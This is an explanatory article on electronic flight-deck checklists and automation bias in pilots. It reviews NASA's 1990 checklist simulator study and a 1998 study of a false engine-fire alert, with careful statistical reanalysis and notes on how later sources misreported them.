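# Errors induced by electronic checklists and automated displays when cues conflict

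## Checklists, alerts and conflicting cues on the flight deck

A flight-deck checklist is a written list of actions and settings that pilots must carry out or confirm at a set point in a flight, or after something goes wrong. For most of aviation's history it was a printed card or booklet. Many airliners now show it on a screen, and some of these electronic checklists use the aircraft's sensors to mark items as done. Other automated displays monitor the engines, hydraulics and other systems. When they detect a fault, they produce an alert, which may be a light, a sound or a message.

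The checklist, the alerts and the instruments usually agree. When they conflict, pilots sometimes follow the automated guidance and take the wrong action, such as shutting down the healthier of two engines. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to determine how much the automation contributes to such errors.

### What a checklist is for

US regulations require every airline to give its crews an approved check procedure so that they don't have to rely on memory. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, also describe the checklist as a way to divide work between the pilots, let them check each other, and put the checks in an order that suits the movement of their hands and eyes across the panels.

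Pilots use normal checklists in routine flight, with separate lists for starting the engines, taxiing, takeoff, approach and landing. At most airlines, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory, then use the list to confirm that the important items are right. One pilot reads out an item, both look at it, and the other states how it is set. Degani and Wiener point out in *Cockpit Checklists*, a later journal article on the same research, that this method gives two layers of protection because the list backs up the pilots' memory and the pilots back up each other.

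Emergency checklists, and the lists for milder faults that manuals often call "abnormal" or "non-normal", deal with events such as an engine fire or a hydraulic failure. Crews rarely need them and have not memorised most of them, so the pilots read each step and do it before going on to the next. However, a few of these lists contain memory items, which the crew must perform from memory and then confirm against the list (Boorman, 2001, *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*). Some emergency lists are meant to restore the failed system, while others only stabilise it so that the flight can continue (Burian, 2006, *Design Guidance for Emergency and Abnormal Checklists in Aviation*). Many have branches with different steps for different circumstances. The paper versions are kept in a booklet called the quick reference handbook.

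Normal and emergency checklists therefore tend to go wrong in different ways. A normal checklist mostly confirms work the pilots have already done, and the typical mistake is to leave something undone. An emergency checklist calls for new actions, some of them drastic, and the crew must first decide what has failed in order to pick the right list.

Airliner crews usually consist of a captain and a first officer, who take turns at the controls from flight to flight. The pilot controlling the aircraft is called the pilot flying. The other, called the pilot not flying or, in newer usage, the pilot monitoring, normally reads the checklist. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Normal Checklists* (2000) advises the responding pilot to answer only after checking or achieving the required setting, and the reader to cross-check the answer before moving on. Crews share the work less uniformly in emergencies.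 According to Burian, one pilot may work through an emergency checklist alone, or the other may monitor or join in fully. One of them must still fly the aircraft, so a second pilot is not always free to check each step.

Crews can fall well short of this advice in practice. Degani and Wiener studied how airline pilots use the normal checklist and why they misuse or skip it, partly by riding along with 42 crews on 72 flights. They began with the typography and layout of the printed list, but came to think that the core problem was the design concepts behind the list and the social conditions of its use. Their journal article describes pilots who gave the correct reply as soon as they heard an item, without looking at the control. The study covered only normal checklists and was not meant to produce error rates, but it gives reason to doubt that a paper list makes pilots look at their instruments.

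### One item on three checklists

Flaps are panels at the rear edge of the wing that pilots extend to fly safely at low speed. Suppose a checklist calls for flaps at 25 degrees, but the crew has left them at 15.

A line on a paper checklist might read "Flaps … 25". The pilot not flying reads out "flaps", and the other pilot should check the flap lever and the position indicator before answering "25". If the flaps are at 15, that pilot should correct them first. But the card isn't connected to the flaps, so if the pilot answers "25" out of habit, the flaps stay at 15 and nothing on the card shows the error. The card also doesn't record progress, so a crew that breaks off to answer the radio must remember where it stopped.

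*Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes two computerised checklists that NASA compared with a paper one in a flight simulator. In one of them, the manually acknowledged checklist, every line starts white and the pilot must touch each in turn. The system reads the flap position only when the pilot touches the flaps line. If the flaps are at 25 degrees, the line turns green and the list moves on; if they are at 15, the line turns amber. At the end of the list, the display brings back any items the crew skipped or left unfinished, and the pilots must complete or override them.

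The other is the automatically sensed checklist, in which the system scans its sensors as soon as a pilot opens the list. If the flaps are at 25 degrees, the line is already green. If they are at 15, the line is white and the pilot has to deal with it. Some items, such as notifying the cabin crew, have no sensor, so the pilot always has to touch them. In the NASA version, about 70 per cent of the items had sensors, so in a properly configured aircraft most of the list was green when it appeared.

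Both electronic checklists catch the wrong flap setting of 15 degrees, which a paper checklist cannot do. They differ when everything seems to be in order. The manually acknowledged checklist requires a touch for every item, which gives the pilot an opportunity to look at the actual control or instrument, though a pilot can also touch first and rely on the colour that appears. The automatically sensed checklist has no such step, so the pilot can rely on the green line instead of looking.

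How far a pilot should trust a green checklist item depends on what the system senses. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Electronic Checklists* (2000) distinguishes between sensing an aircraft system's state and sensing a switch's position. If a pilot moves the flap lever to 25 but the flaps jam at 15, a checklist that senses the lever position will turn green, while one that senses the flap position will not. Sensing the system's state is more accurate, but some systems respond slowly, and a pilot who sees the item still incomplete may repeat the action and in some cases reverse it.

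The guidance recommended using sensors for some items and making the crew responsible for the rest, partly because pilots who know the system senses everything may lose the awareness that comes from scanning the controls. The UK Civil Aviation Authority withdrew the document in November 2026, and newer European regulations had already made parts of it out of date, so it is evidence of what specialists thought in 2000, not of current rules.

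### From alert to procedure

When pilots who use a paper handbook notice an alert, they look at the instruments, decide what has failed, search the handbook for the matching checklist, and make sure it is the right one before starting the procedure. Burian lists the features of a paper checklist that help with this last check: its title, a description of the condition, and sometimes a picture of the lights or the message that the crew should be seeing. These steps take time, and a crew under pressure can open the wrong checklist.

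Electronic checklists that use sensor data can save the crew steps. According to Boorman, a fault message on the Boeing 777 automatically places the corresponding checklist in a queue for the crew. This removes a known error with paper checklists, in which pilots carry out the wrong list for the message. The electronic system can also fill in details. A paper checklist for an engine fire may contain the step "Fire bottle (right or left)", which refers to an extinguisher that discharges into the engine. In an example from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, the electronic version reads "Fire bottle right", so the crew no longer has to remember which engine is on fire.

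An alert and its checklist can both depend on a single sensor reading. For example, a detector at the right engine triggers an alert, which brings up the checklist for that engine. If the detector is faulty or has picked up only part of the problem, the checklist will match the alert but be wrong for the aircraft. The pilot may also take the checklist as confirmation of the alert, even though both rely on the same detector.

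The British guidance warned that "pilots may accept the offered checklist too easily". It also discussed what a system should do when several faults occur together. The system can show all the relevant checklists and leave the order to the crew, rank them, or show only the one it computes to be most urgent. Showing only one reduces a busy crew's workload the most, but the crew could follow the wrong checklist if the system lacks some of the facts.

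These warnings come from the research behind the guidance, *Development of Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Electronic Checklists* (Nicholls and Leathley, 2000). Nicholls and Leathley collected more than 140 possible benefits and harms from a workshop with pilots and other specialists, incident databases, the literature and observation of crews at work. They wrote that experiments on how pilots interact with such systems were not generally practicable, and that their choices on those questions rested largely on subjective judgement. The warning about accepting a checklist too easily is therefore informed opinion, and there is no figure for how often this happens. The research also does not settle whether a command display, which shows the pilot what to do, misleads more than a status display, which shows only a system's condition.

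### When cues conflict

A cue is any piece of evidence about the state of a system, such as a gauge reading, an alert, a vibration or a smell of smoke. Cues conflict when they support different diagnoses or actions.

In a hypothetical example, the fire alert for a twin-engine airliner's right engine comes on shortly after takeoff, and the checklist for a fire in that engine appears on the screen. The right engine's temperature is normal and it is producing full thrust. The left engine has set off no alert, but it is vibrating and losing thrust. The alert and checklist are reasons to shut down the right engine, but the gauge readings are a reason to keep it running, because the aircraft depends on its thrust. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but if the crew shuts down the right engine, the aircraft will depend on a left engine that is already failing.

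The answer is hard to judge in flight, because a fire can begin before the temperature gauge shows it, and ignoring a real engine fire is dangerous. Pilots also get little practice at this kind of judgement. *Airplane Turbofan Engine Operation and Malfunctions*, a training text for flight crews, notes that many crews have felt unprepared to diagnose engine trouble because it is rare and simulators reproduce it imperfectly. Burian recommends that checklists include extra information for telling a fault apart from others when its signs are ambiguous or misleading, and a way to test any warning that is often false.

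Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, distinguish two errors a crew can make in such a case. A commission error is following an automated directive or alert that other available evidence contradicts. Shutting down the right engine because of the alert is a commission error if that engine is healthy. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not signal it. The same crew could make this error too, within a minute of the first, by overlooking the failing left engine because no alert has come on for it.

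Automation bias is the use of automated output as a shortcut, in place of seeking and weighing other evidence. It is a proposed explanation for the two errors, but making either error doesn't prove that a crew was biased. A crew that reads every gauge, discusses the situation, and still wrongly concludes that the alert is right has made a commission error without taking a shortcut. Counting wrong shutdowns is therefore not enough, by itself, to determine how the pilots reached their decisions.

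A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine while using an electronic checklist may have done so because they trusted the fire alert. Fire alerts also sound on flight decks with paper handbooks, so the pilot could have made the same error with a paper checklist. A fair test of the electronic checklist has to keep the alert the same and change only the checklist.

The question is whether automated guidance makes a wrong action more likely when cues conflict, and if so, why. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, suggested that it does, because more automatic procedures discourage crews from gathering information. Boorman's work at Boeing is the main support for the view that electronic checklists prevent more errors than they cause. Others would attribute the errors to earlier misdiagnosis, since a crew that has misread the fault will carry out the wrong procedure whether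 it reads the steps from paper or from a screen.

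## The 1990 NASA simulator study of paper and electronic checklists

In the winter of 1990, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani of NASA ran a simulator experiment that varied only the checklist. Twelve two-pilot airline crews flew the same trip, four with a paper checklist, four with a manually acknowledged electronic checklist and four with an automatically sensed electronic one. Just after the last takeoff, every crew got the same brief engine fire warning, and both engines lost thrust, the right one much more than the left. Six crews then shut down the left engine, the healthier one, and five of those six had an electronic checklist.

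This result, which researchers still cite as early evidence that automation leads pilots into error, is weak evidence on its own. The study had so few crews that chance would often produce a similar split, and the observer in the cockpit gave the best marks to the group with the most shutdowns.

Several papers describe this experiment, and readers could mistake them for separate studies, but they all draw on the same twelve crews. In 1991 Degani and Palmer reported how the degree of automation affected the crews, and presented evidence for a possible drawback of a checklist that fully duplicates the pilots' own monitoring. Mosier and colleagues used the engine emergency to study decision making. Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, re-examined the videotapes to study how pilots pick up information from each other's movements, and also reported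 the shutdown counts from the 1992 analysis.

### The flight and the engine emergency

Palmer and Degani designed the electronic checklists to reduce mistakes in working through a list. *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists* (Myers, 2016) cites four such mistakes from their 1991 paper. A pilot may lose track of the current item and skip it, skip an item because of an interruption, put an item off and forget to return to it, or say an item is done when it isn't. All four happen while a crew is carrying out a list it has already opened. The engine emergency raised a different problem, because the crew had to decide whether to shut down an engine.

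The 24 pilots worked for one large US airline and volunteered after seeing posters in its flight operations room. Each flew in their airline rank, as captain or first officer, and the researchers randomly assigned the crews to the checklists. The simulator represented a twin-engine airliner for about 200 passengers, with touchscreens for the flight instruments and aircraft systems. The electronic checklists appeared on the lower half of a screen, below the controls for systems such as fuel and hydraulics. The paper crews had a printed card for normal checklists and a booklet in the style of Boeing's quick reference handbook for everything else.

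Every crew had one full day of training, but the groups may still have differed slightly in how well they knew their checklists. Airline pilots already knew how to use a card and a booklet, while NASA had designed the electronic checklists for the study. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from unfamiliarity with the electronic checklists, and that part would shrink with practice.

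In both electronic versions, the pilots still had to choose which checklist to open. The software tracked the items on that list but did not diagnose the fault. Segal mentions this only briefly, as one reason the automation saved the crews so little work, but it strongly affects what the experiment can show.

The researchers tried to make the flights realistic. Air traffic controllers spoke to the crews by radio and played the pilots of other aircraft in the area, using a device that disguised their voices. The simulator operator acted as gate agent, mechanic and flight attendant, and climbed to the cockpit to deliver documents. The crews flew from San Francisco to Sacramento, on to Stockton and back to San Francisco, then set off for Los Angeles.

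Before that last takeoff, the crews learned of birds near the end of the runway. When the aircraft reached a set speed after takeoff, an "Engine Fire" light flashed for nine seconds and an audible warning sounded. At the same time, the crew of another aircraft, which had just taken off from a parallel runway, radioed that they had hit birds and wanted to return. The fire light then went out, and there were no other signs of a fire, such as excessive engine temperatures. But both engines were performing badly. The right engine produced very little thrust and its readings were very low, and the pilots could hear a low-frequency vibration.

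Segal does not say which engine the fire warning was for, but it was probably the left. Six crews shut down the left engine, although the gauges gave them no reason to single it out. If the warning had been for the right engine, it would have agreed with the gauges, and six experienced crews would have shut down an engine that nothing on the flight deck had indicated. This is an inference from the crews' behaviour, and confirming it would require the original simulation script.

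On that reading, the crews faced the kind of conflict that makes a commission error possible. The alert was a reason to shut down the left engine. The reasons to keep it running were that the alert had disappeared, temperatures were not high, and the right engine, which the crew would then depend on, was producing hardly any thrust. The other crew's radio call also offered an explanation for the whole event, since birds can damage both engines at once.

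Crews that made the error took on more risk, but all twelve crews landed safely in the simulator.

### One crew, two crews, three crews

Mosier's analysis treated keeping both engines running as the right decision. The number of crews that shut down an engine rose by one with each step up in automation. The table also gives the cockpit observer's average ratings, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

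| | Paper | Manually acknowledged | Automatically sensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews that shut down an engine | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Communication and decision making | 3.88 | 3.83 | 4.3 |
| Workload management | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| Checklists, procedures and aircraft handling | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

Segal first defines the error as shutting down the left engine, and counts one paper crew and five electronic crews that made it. Segal later defines it as shutting down any engine, and counts one, two and three crews. Both counts total six, so every crew that shut down an engine seems to have chosen the left one.

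The figures that later authors usually quote, 75% and 25%, represent three of four crews and one of four crews. One of the three crews with the automatically sensed checklist restarted its engine immediately. Counting that crew as having caught its own mistake would change the comparison to two of four against one of four.

Mosier's analysis did not include a rigorous statistical test, as Segal pointed out, but the results can be checked with Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups. If the checklist made no difference, the same four of the eight crews would have shut down an engine with either checklist, and only random assignment decided which group they fell into. There are 70 ways to pick four crews out of eight, and in 34 of them the crews divide at least as unevenly as three to one, in one direction or the other. Random assignment alone would therefore give a split at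 least this uneven about half the time (two-sided p = 34/70, or about 0.49).

Combining the two electronic groups doesn't make the difference statistically significant. Shutdowns by one of the four paper crews and five of the eight electronic crews give a p-value of about 0.55, and the conventional threshold is 0.05. The analysis most favourable to Mosier's conclusion would use the order of the groups, since shutdowns rose steadily from paper to manual to automatic. An exact test for that trend gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.32.

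These figures can't rule out an effect of the checklist, because the experiment had only four crews in each group. With groups that small, the p-value for the comparison between paper and automatic could fall below 0.05 only if all four crews in one group shut down an engine and none in the other did. Suppose the true shutdown rates were 75 per cent with the automatic checklist and 25 per cent with paper. The chance that all four automatic crews would shut down an engine is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, and the chance that no paper crew would do so is the same. The chance of both is about 10 per cent, so the experiment would miss even this very large effect about nine times out of ten.

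By the usual formula, a researcher needs about 15 crews per checklist for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 75 and 25 per cent, or about 19 with a correction that brings the formula closer to Fisher's test. A smaller difference would take many more crews to detect, though it would still matter a great deal to an airline. Segal saw getting a large enough sample as a general difficulty with realistic simulation, because expert pilots are hard to recruit and simulator time is expensive.

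The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of wrong shutdowns is 19 to 99 per cent for three crews of four, and 1 to 81 per cent for one of four. The counts are therefore consistent with the automatically sensed checklist tripling the rate or reducing it.

The design still had strengths: random assignment, crews from a single airline and the same emergency for every crew. The shutdowns also followed the order expected if automation were the cause. That was a good reason to run a larger experiment, but the percentages are not reliable estimates of how often pilots make this error.

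### What the crews talked about

Besides counting engine shutdowns, Mosier and colleagues examined what the pilots said to each other. Crews that kept both engines running discussed more information about the state of the aircraft than crews that shut one down. On average, crews also discussed fewer items of this information as the checklist became more automated. Both findings fit the researchers' explanation of why automation leads to errors.

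However, Segal also counted every remark between the pilots, adjusted for the length of the flight, and found no significant difference in how much the three groups talked. If both counts are right, the automatic crews talked about as much as the paper crews but spent less of that talk on the condition of the aircraft. Segal wondered whether they were discussing how to operate the checklist system, but did not analyse the content of the remarks to find out.

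It is also unclear whether the discussion came before the decision. Talking through the evidence may lead a crew to keep both engines running, but keeping them running also leaves the crew with two damaged engines to watch and talk about, while a crew that has shut one down has settled that part of the problem. Segal found that the crews that shut down an engine did 58 per cent of their talking after the bird strike, against 45 per cent for the crews that did not. The difference was statistically significant, but Segal could not tell whether the extra talk led to the shutdown or followed from it.

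Mosier and colleagues also compared performing a procedure "from memory" with performing it from the checklist, a comparison that later authors rarely mention. They concluded that working from memory could discourage crews from gathering information too. In their view, a crew running through well-learned steps does not have to consult the aircraft's systems directly, and neither does a crew that trusts the checklist's account of the aircraft.

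Segal describes three groups of crews, one for each checklist, and no separate memory group. The comparison was therefore probably between crews that happened to act from memory and crews that opened the list first. If so, the result is hard to interpret because the crews were not assigned to either method. Pilots who are already certain of their diagnosis may be the most likely to act without opening a list, in which case their certainty would explain both why they acted from memory and why they made the mistake.

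The memory comparison complicates the usual lesson of the study, because a crew with a paper handbook can also shut down an engine from memory. If that is as harmful as relying on an automatically sensed checklist, then the danger is acting without looking, and a screen is only one thing that can encourage it.

### Where the pilots looked

Segal's videotapes can't show whether the pilots looked at the engine gauges before acting, which would be the most direct evidence on this point. Segal relied mainly on cameras behind the pilots, and the pilots wore no eye-trackers. The research assistants who coded the tapes recorded four actions: touching one's own checklist display, pointing at it, pointing out of the window, and turning to look at the other pilot's checklist display. They did not record looks at the engine instruments, and they would have missed any quick glance a pilot made without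 moving their head.

The tapes show that the pilot flying spent significantly more time looking across at the other pilot's display with the manually acknowledged checklist than with the automatically sensed or paper one. The other pilot was touching the screen for 60 per cent of this looking time with the manually acknowledged checklist and 72 per cent with the automatically sensed one, against 12.5 per cent with paper, so a hand moving towards a screen seems to draw the other pilot's attention.

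This suggests that requiring a touch for each item may have an unplanned benefit, because it lets the second pilot see what the first is doing. But the looks took up only about 2.4 per cent of the flight, and two of the four crews with the manually acknowledged checklist still shut down the left engine. Segal also warned that watching a colleague's hands could draw the flying pilot's attention away from the aircraft.

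Segal expected pilots with the automatically sensed checklist to touch the screen much less, since the system checked most items itself. The pilots handling the checklist did touch it somewhat less, but the difference was not statistically significant. Segal inferred that many of the touches were for managing the display, such as opening pages and clearing finished lists. The two electronic checklists therefore differed less in practice than their designs suggest, which makes it harder to attribute the extra shutdown in the automatic group to pilots touching the screen less.

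### The observer's opposite verdict

An experienced pilot sat in the cockpit throughout every flight and rated the crews. The four crews that used the automatically sensed checklist received the best ratings in every category in the table, although three of them had shut down the left engine.

The automatic crews were also faster at routine work. They finished the after-engine-start checklist significantly faster than both other groups, and the taxi checklist significantly faster than the manual crews and somewhat faster than the paper crews. The manual and paper crews did not differ on either checklist. Both checklists covered ordinary procedures on the ground, where the automatically sensed checklist worked as NASA had intended.

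The evidence for the observer's preference is weaker than the averages suggest. Across measures such as communication, management style and coordination, the difference between the three groups was not quite significant (p = 0.097), although a direct comparison between the automatic and paper crews reached 0.05. The figures Segal reports imply that these tests treated four ratings of each crew as separate observations. This overstates the amount of evidence, because one observer gave all four ratings and a crew rated highly on one measure will often be rated highly on the others. The observer could also see which checklist each crew had.

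In the observer's ratings of how individual pilots handled the emergency, the manual crews scored lowest. The automatic crews scored slightly higher than the paper crews, but the difference was not statistically significant. The observer did not mark the automatic crews down for the shutdowns.

Two former airline captains later rated the crews from the videotapes. They gave nearly everyone a 3 out of 5, and their scores did not agree with each other or with the cockpit observer's. Segal called the tape ratings "quite useless".

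Segal was reluctant to conclude that the observer was wrong, given how much experience the observer had in rating crews for NASA. Segal suggested instead that the observer may have noticed some of the same differences between crews that Mosier had. The observer tended to give lower marks to crews that talked more, and the crews that shut down an engine did a larger share of their talking during the emergency. This may be true of individual crews, but it doesn't explain why the group with the most shutdowns had the highest average marks.

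Segal also argues that a single yes-or-no measure can't capture how well a crew handled such a complicated event. Because the bird strike came straight after takeoff, there was a strong case for landing as soon as possible, and many training programmes teach pilots to solve problems on the ground when they can. Segal therefore ranked the crews by how quickly they completed the flight. Five of the six fastest crews had electronic checklists, three of them manual and two automatic.

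That is exactly the same split as for the shutdowns: five of eight electronic crews and one of four paper crews. Fisher's test gives the same p-value, about 0.55. Anyone who takes the shutdown counts as evidence that electronic checklists are dangerous would have to give equal weight to the evidence that they get a damaged aircraft home sooner. (The ranking used the total time for the flight, which seems to include the checklists before takeoff, so some of the advantage may have come from quicker work on the ground.)

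The two measures don't deserve equal weight for every purpose. Shutting down the better engine is a specific and potentially fatal mistake, and saving a few minutes would not make up for it. The observer's ratings also measured something other than that decision, since a crew can share the work well, communicate clearly, fly accurately and still shut down the wrong engine. But Segal reasonably concluded that the performance data were too thin and contradictory to support advice on which checklist to install.

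### How later authors retold the experiment

Later accounts give the percentages but omit most of the detail. In 2000 an article in Aviation Today, a trade publication, reported that 25 per cent of "the pilots" with paper checklists had "shut down an engine", against 75 per cent of "the crews" with automatic sensing. It did not mention that each percentage came from four crews, or that half of the crews with the manually acknowledged checklist also shut down an engine. The article was mainly about a newer experiment on automation and decision making, and it credited the checklist result to "other researchers", although Kathleen Mosier was an author of both studies.

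In other accounts of the study, the checklist itself gave bad advice. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) describes it as recommending that the crew shut down the wrong engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), a philosophical article by Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, calls the study "seminal" and states that the checklist "erroneously advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire". The article reports that 75 per cent of pilots complied, compared with 25 per cent with a traditional checklist.

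Segal's account differs on several points. The fire warning lasted nine seconds and no other sign of fire followed, so the crew had no burning engine to confuse with a sound one. The percentages refer to crews, and since the two pilots in a crew decide together, counting pilots would double the apparent sample size. Most importantly, Segal does not say the checklist recommended an engine. The warning came from the aircraft's alerting system, and the pilots decided which checklist to open.

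The accounts can be reconciled if the checklist recommended the wrong action only in a loose sense. A checklist for a fire in the left engine would normally include shutting that engine down, so a crew that opened it would find that instruction. But the paper crews had a booklet for the same emergency, which would contain the same instruction.

What the experiment tested depends on which account is correct. If the electronic checklist had given false advice that the paper one lacked, a difference between the groups would show that some pilots follow bad advice. It would show little about electronic checklists as such, because the groups would have had different information. In Segal's version, all the crews got the same warning and had to find the procedure themselves, and only the form of the checklist differed. A reliable difference under those conditions would be more surprising, because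 it would mean that the way a display tracks the steps of a procedure can affect whether a crew chooses the right procedure.

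## The view that automatic checklists discourage information gathering

Mosier and colleagues argue that more automatic procedures discourage information gathering. Their account depends on whether pilots look at the checklist or at a system's own instruments to find out the system's state. They do not assume that pilots are lazy or trust computers blindly.

Twelve crews are too few to establish that automatic checklists discourage information gathering. The main support for this view is the reasoning behind it, which is plausible, and a 1998 study of pilots and automated messages by Mosier and other colleagues.

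### How less looking could lead to a shutdown

A pilot working from a paper list has to look at the fuel valve's indicator to learn whether the valve is closed. With an automatically sensed checklist, the answer is already on the screen. Looking at the indicator still takes a second or two, but in routine flight it has almost no benefit. If the sensor is right 999 times in 1,000, a pilot who keeps checking will find a discrepancy about once in every 1,000 items. Looking less often is reasonable under those conditions, so even a conscientious pilot could form the habit.

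A pilot who stops looking for information also misses what the checklist's designers left out. Someone who glances at the left engine's readings to confirm a setting may notice that the right engine, shown beside it, is losing thrust. Mosier (2009) argues more broadly, in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, that decision aids often present only the data that someone has judged necessary, which makes it hard for pilots to see whether the underlying readings agree. Smoke or an odd sound can also be critical in diagnosing a fault, and a checklist may have no sensor for either.

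The loss is worst when the contrary evidence is a normal reading, because the pilot has to look for it, whereas a fire alert attracts attention. Yet normal readings can be very informative. Suppose an engine has five other fire indicators, each of which would respond to a real fire four times out of five, independently of the others. All five would fail to respond in only one real fire in 3,125 (0.2⁵). Real indicators are not independent, since a fire in its first seconds may not have affected any of them, so all five would fail together much more often than that. Even so, a pilot could learn a lot by spending a few seconds looking at instruments with normal readings.

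Once the crew has started the procedure, the checklist gives them little reason to reconsider. A typical engine-fire checklist has them reduce thrust, cut off the fuel and then discharge an extinguisher. The checklist's fuel item turns green when the valve closes, even if the engine is healthy. The sensors confirm that the pilots have carried out the step, but can't show whether they chose the right engine. The crew can't undo the extinguisher discharge. They may be able to restart the engine, as one crew did in NASA's simulator, but a restart takes time and altitude that an aircraft may not have just after takeoff.

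The weak point in this account is its timing. NASA's crews saw a checklist's green lines only after opening it, so the green lines on the engine-fire checklist could not have affected the choice to open it. They could have affected what happened next, if a crew opened the checklist provisionally and then worked through it without going back to the gauges. Or pilots who had seen many green checklists before the emergency could have come to treat the flight deck as already checked, and carried that habit into it. But NASA's crews had only a day of training and three short flights to form such a habit. A study of pilots who had used the system for years would test this better.

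### Acting from memory

Mosier and colleagues argue that emergency steps performed from memory also discourage information gathering. Pilots rehearse these steps until each one prompts the next, without needing to check a gauge in between.

Time pressure may add to the problem. Pilots quoted in *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, a paper on how airline pilots carry out these steps, suggested that having to act from memory implies urgency, and the paper notes that people become less accurate as they speed up. It also discusses confirmation bias, the tendency to focus on evidence that supports a belief and discount evidence against it. A pilot who already believes the left engine is on fire is less likely to notice signs that it isn't.

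The criticism therefore applies to any checklist performed automatically, whether by a machine or by an inattentive person. Degani and Wiener, for example, saw pilots using a printed card answer checklist items without looking.

The view that automatic checklists discourage information gathering is hard to refute by comparing error rates alone. If crews using paper checklists made as many errors as crews using automatic ones, a defender could reply that the paper crews must have been acting from memory. To rule out that reply, a researcher would have to measure how much the pilots looked at their instruments separately from whether they made the error.

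The view also doesn't specify how much information a crew should gather. Airlines have memory items because reading a list would take too long in some emergencies, and a crew can't examine every gauge while an engine burns. Mosier describes a 2007 experiment on this conflict between speed and thoroughness. Pilots who met contradictory information took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Pilots searched significantly less thoroughly and were less accurate when the researchers pressed them for a quick diagnosis.

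That experiment partly supports the argument, because it suggests that pilots become more careful once they come across contrary evidence. Crews who check less could therefore miss evidence that would have made them more careful. But the experiment also shows that time pressure can cut a search short, whatever kind of checklist the crew has, and an engine fire just after takeoff puts crews with paper checklists under time pressure too.

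Automation doesn't always stop pilots from gathering information. In a 2004 study of incident reports, Jacobson and Mosier found that pilots dealing with equipment problems were more likely to describe checking one indicator against another than pilots dealing with nearby traffic in good visibility. The pilots chose which events to report and described their own actions, so the reports may overstate how careful pilots usually are.

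### The 1998 glass-cockpit study

By the mid-1990s Mosier's research had moved from checklists to automated aids of all kinds. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) argued that such aids often cut short the decision-making process of even very experienced people. They described two parallel studies, one with students and one with professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick published the study of pilots in full in 1998.

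The researchers recruited 25 airline pilots who flew glass-cockpit aircraft, in which screens replace most of the traditional dials. Each pilot flew alone in a part-task simulator, which reproduces only some of a real flight deck's tasks. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the flights ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the displays closely resembled those of the Boeing 747-400.

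The researchers designed two kinds of problem. In some events, the automation failed without an alert. A new altitude or radio frequency did not load correctly, or the aircraft did not properly carry out a turn the pilot had commanded, but the pilot could detect the failure from other displays. In the remaining event, the alerting system displayed an engine fire message that nothing else on the flight deck supported.

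Pilots missed about 55 per cent of the silent failures. These misses are omission errors, and Jovchevski and colleagues point out that the more experienced pilots in the study were more prone to them than the less experienced ones. Mosier has since suggested that this happens because experience can lead pilots to see what they expect to see.

Every pilot shut down the engine in response to the false fire message, although none of the five other indicators of an engine fire appeared. (Aviation Today reports that "virtually all" of them did.) The pilots had received a reminder about those indicators during their preparation. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

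Chance could plausibly explain the split between three crews and one in the earlier experiment, but not this result. When all of 20 or more pilots do the same thing, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate starts above 80 per cent. It is uncertain how far the result applies beyond this simulator and this message.

Shutting down the engine may not have been a mistake. If *p* is the probability of a real fire, a pilot who is unsure should shut down when *p* times the harm from ignoring a fire exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm from losing a healthy engine. If ignoring a fire is ten times as harmful, that means shutting down whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The pilots' questionnaire answers weaken this defence, since they said it would be safer not to shut down. But they answered with no fire message in front of them, and people can be more willing to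 take risks in a questionnaire than in flight.

### Cues that had never appeared

When the pilots explained their decisions, 67 per cent remembered at least one supporting indicator that the simulator had not shown, and cited it as a reason for having shut down the engine. (No whole number out of 25 pilots gives 67 per cent, so the figure must refer to a slightly smaller group, such as 14 of 21.) Mosier calls this "phantom memory" and treats it as a case of false coherence, in which a person sees a consistent picture although the cues conflict. On this account, the experienced pilots filled in the missing indicators from their knowledge of what an engine fire should look like.

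If these pilots had checked all five indicators and registered the readings, they should have remembered that the readings were normal. Their false memories therefore suggest that most of them either did not look or looked without registering the normal readings. Either explanation would fit the claim that automation keeps contrary evidence from influencing pilots' decisions.

The memories may instead have formed after the shutdown. A pilot who has just shut down an engine has a motive to recall good reasons for doing it, and the reminder before the flight had listed some. If so, the false memories were part of how the pilots justified the shutdown, and they are little evidence of what the pilots believed when shutting down the engine. The 1998 result is consistent with both explanations. False memories also don't explain why the remaining third of the pilots shut down the engine, since those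 pilots recalled no support beyond the message.

On either reading, researchers and accident investigators can't rely on pilots' own accounts of which instruments they checked, because a pilot may sincerely describe a careful cross-check that never happened.

The study was originally designed to test whether accountability reduces these errors. Putting some pilots under pressure to account for their performance made no significant difference. In a later analysis of the same data, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Since every pilot obeyed the false fire message, the difference in errors must have come from the silent failures.

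This finding modestly supports the information-gathering view because it links more checking to fewer errors among pilots who all had the same displays. But the researchers did not control how accountable the pilots felt, and careful pilots may be more likely to report feeling accountable. Feeling accountable also did not prevent the engine shutdowns.

### What a study without paper can show

The main objection to using the 1998 study in this argument is that it had no paper condition. Every pilot flew with the same automated displays, so the study could not test whether a paper checklist would have led them to gather more information. It shows that experienced pilots will act on an alert that nothing else supports, but they might have done the same with a paper handbook.

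The 100 per cent rate makes it harder to blame the checklist. If a fire message alone makes every pilot shut down an engine, an electronic checklist can't raise the rate, and the alert may fully explain the error. Pilots might also obey automation for reasons unrelated to how much information they gather. Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts, and the magazine added that they may defer to a computer as an authority.

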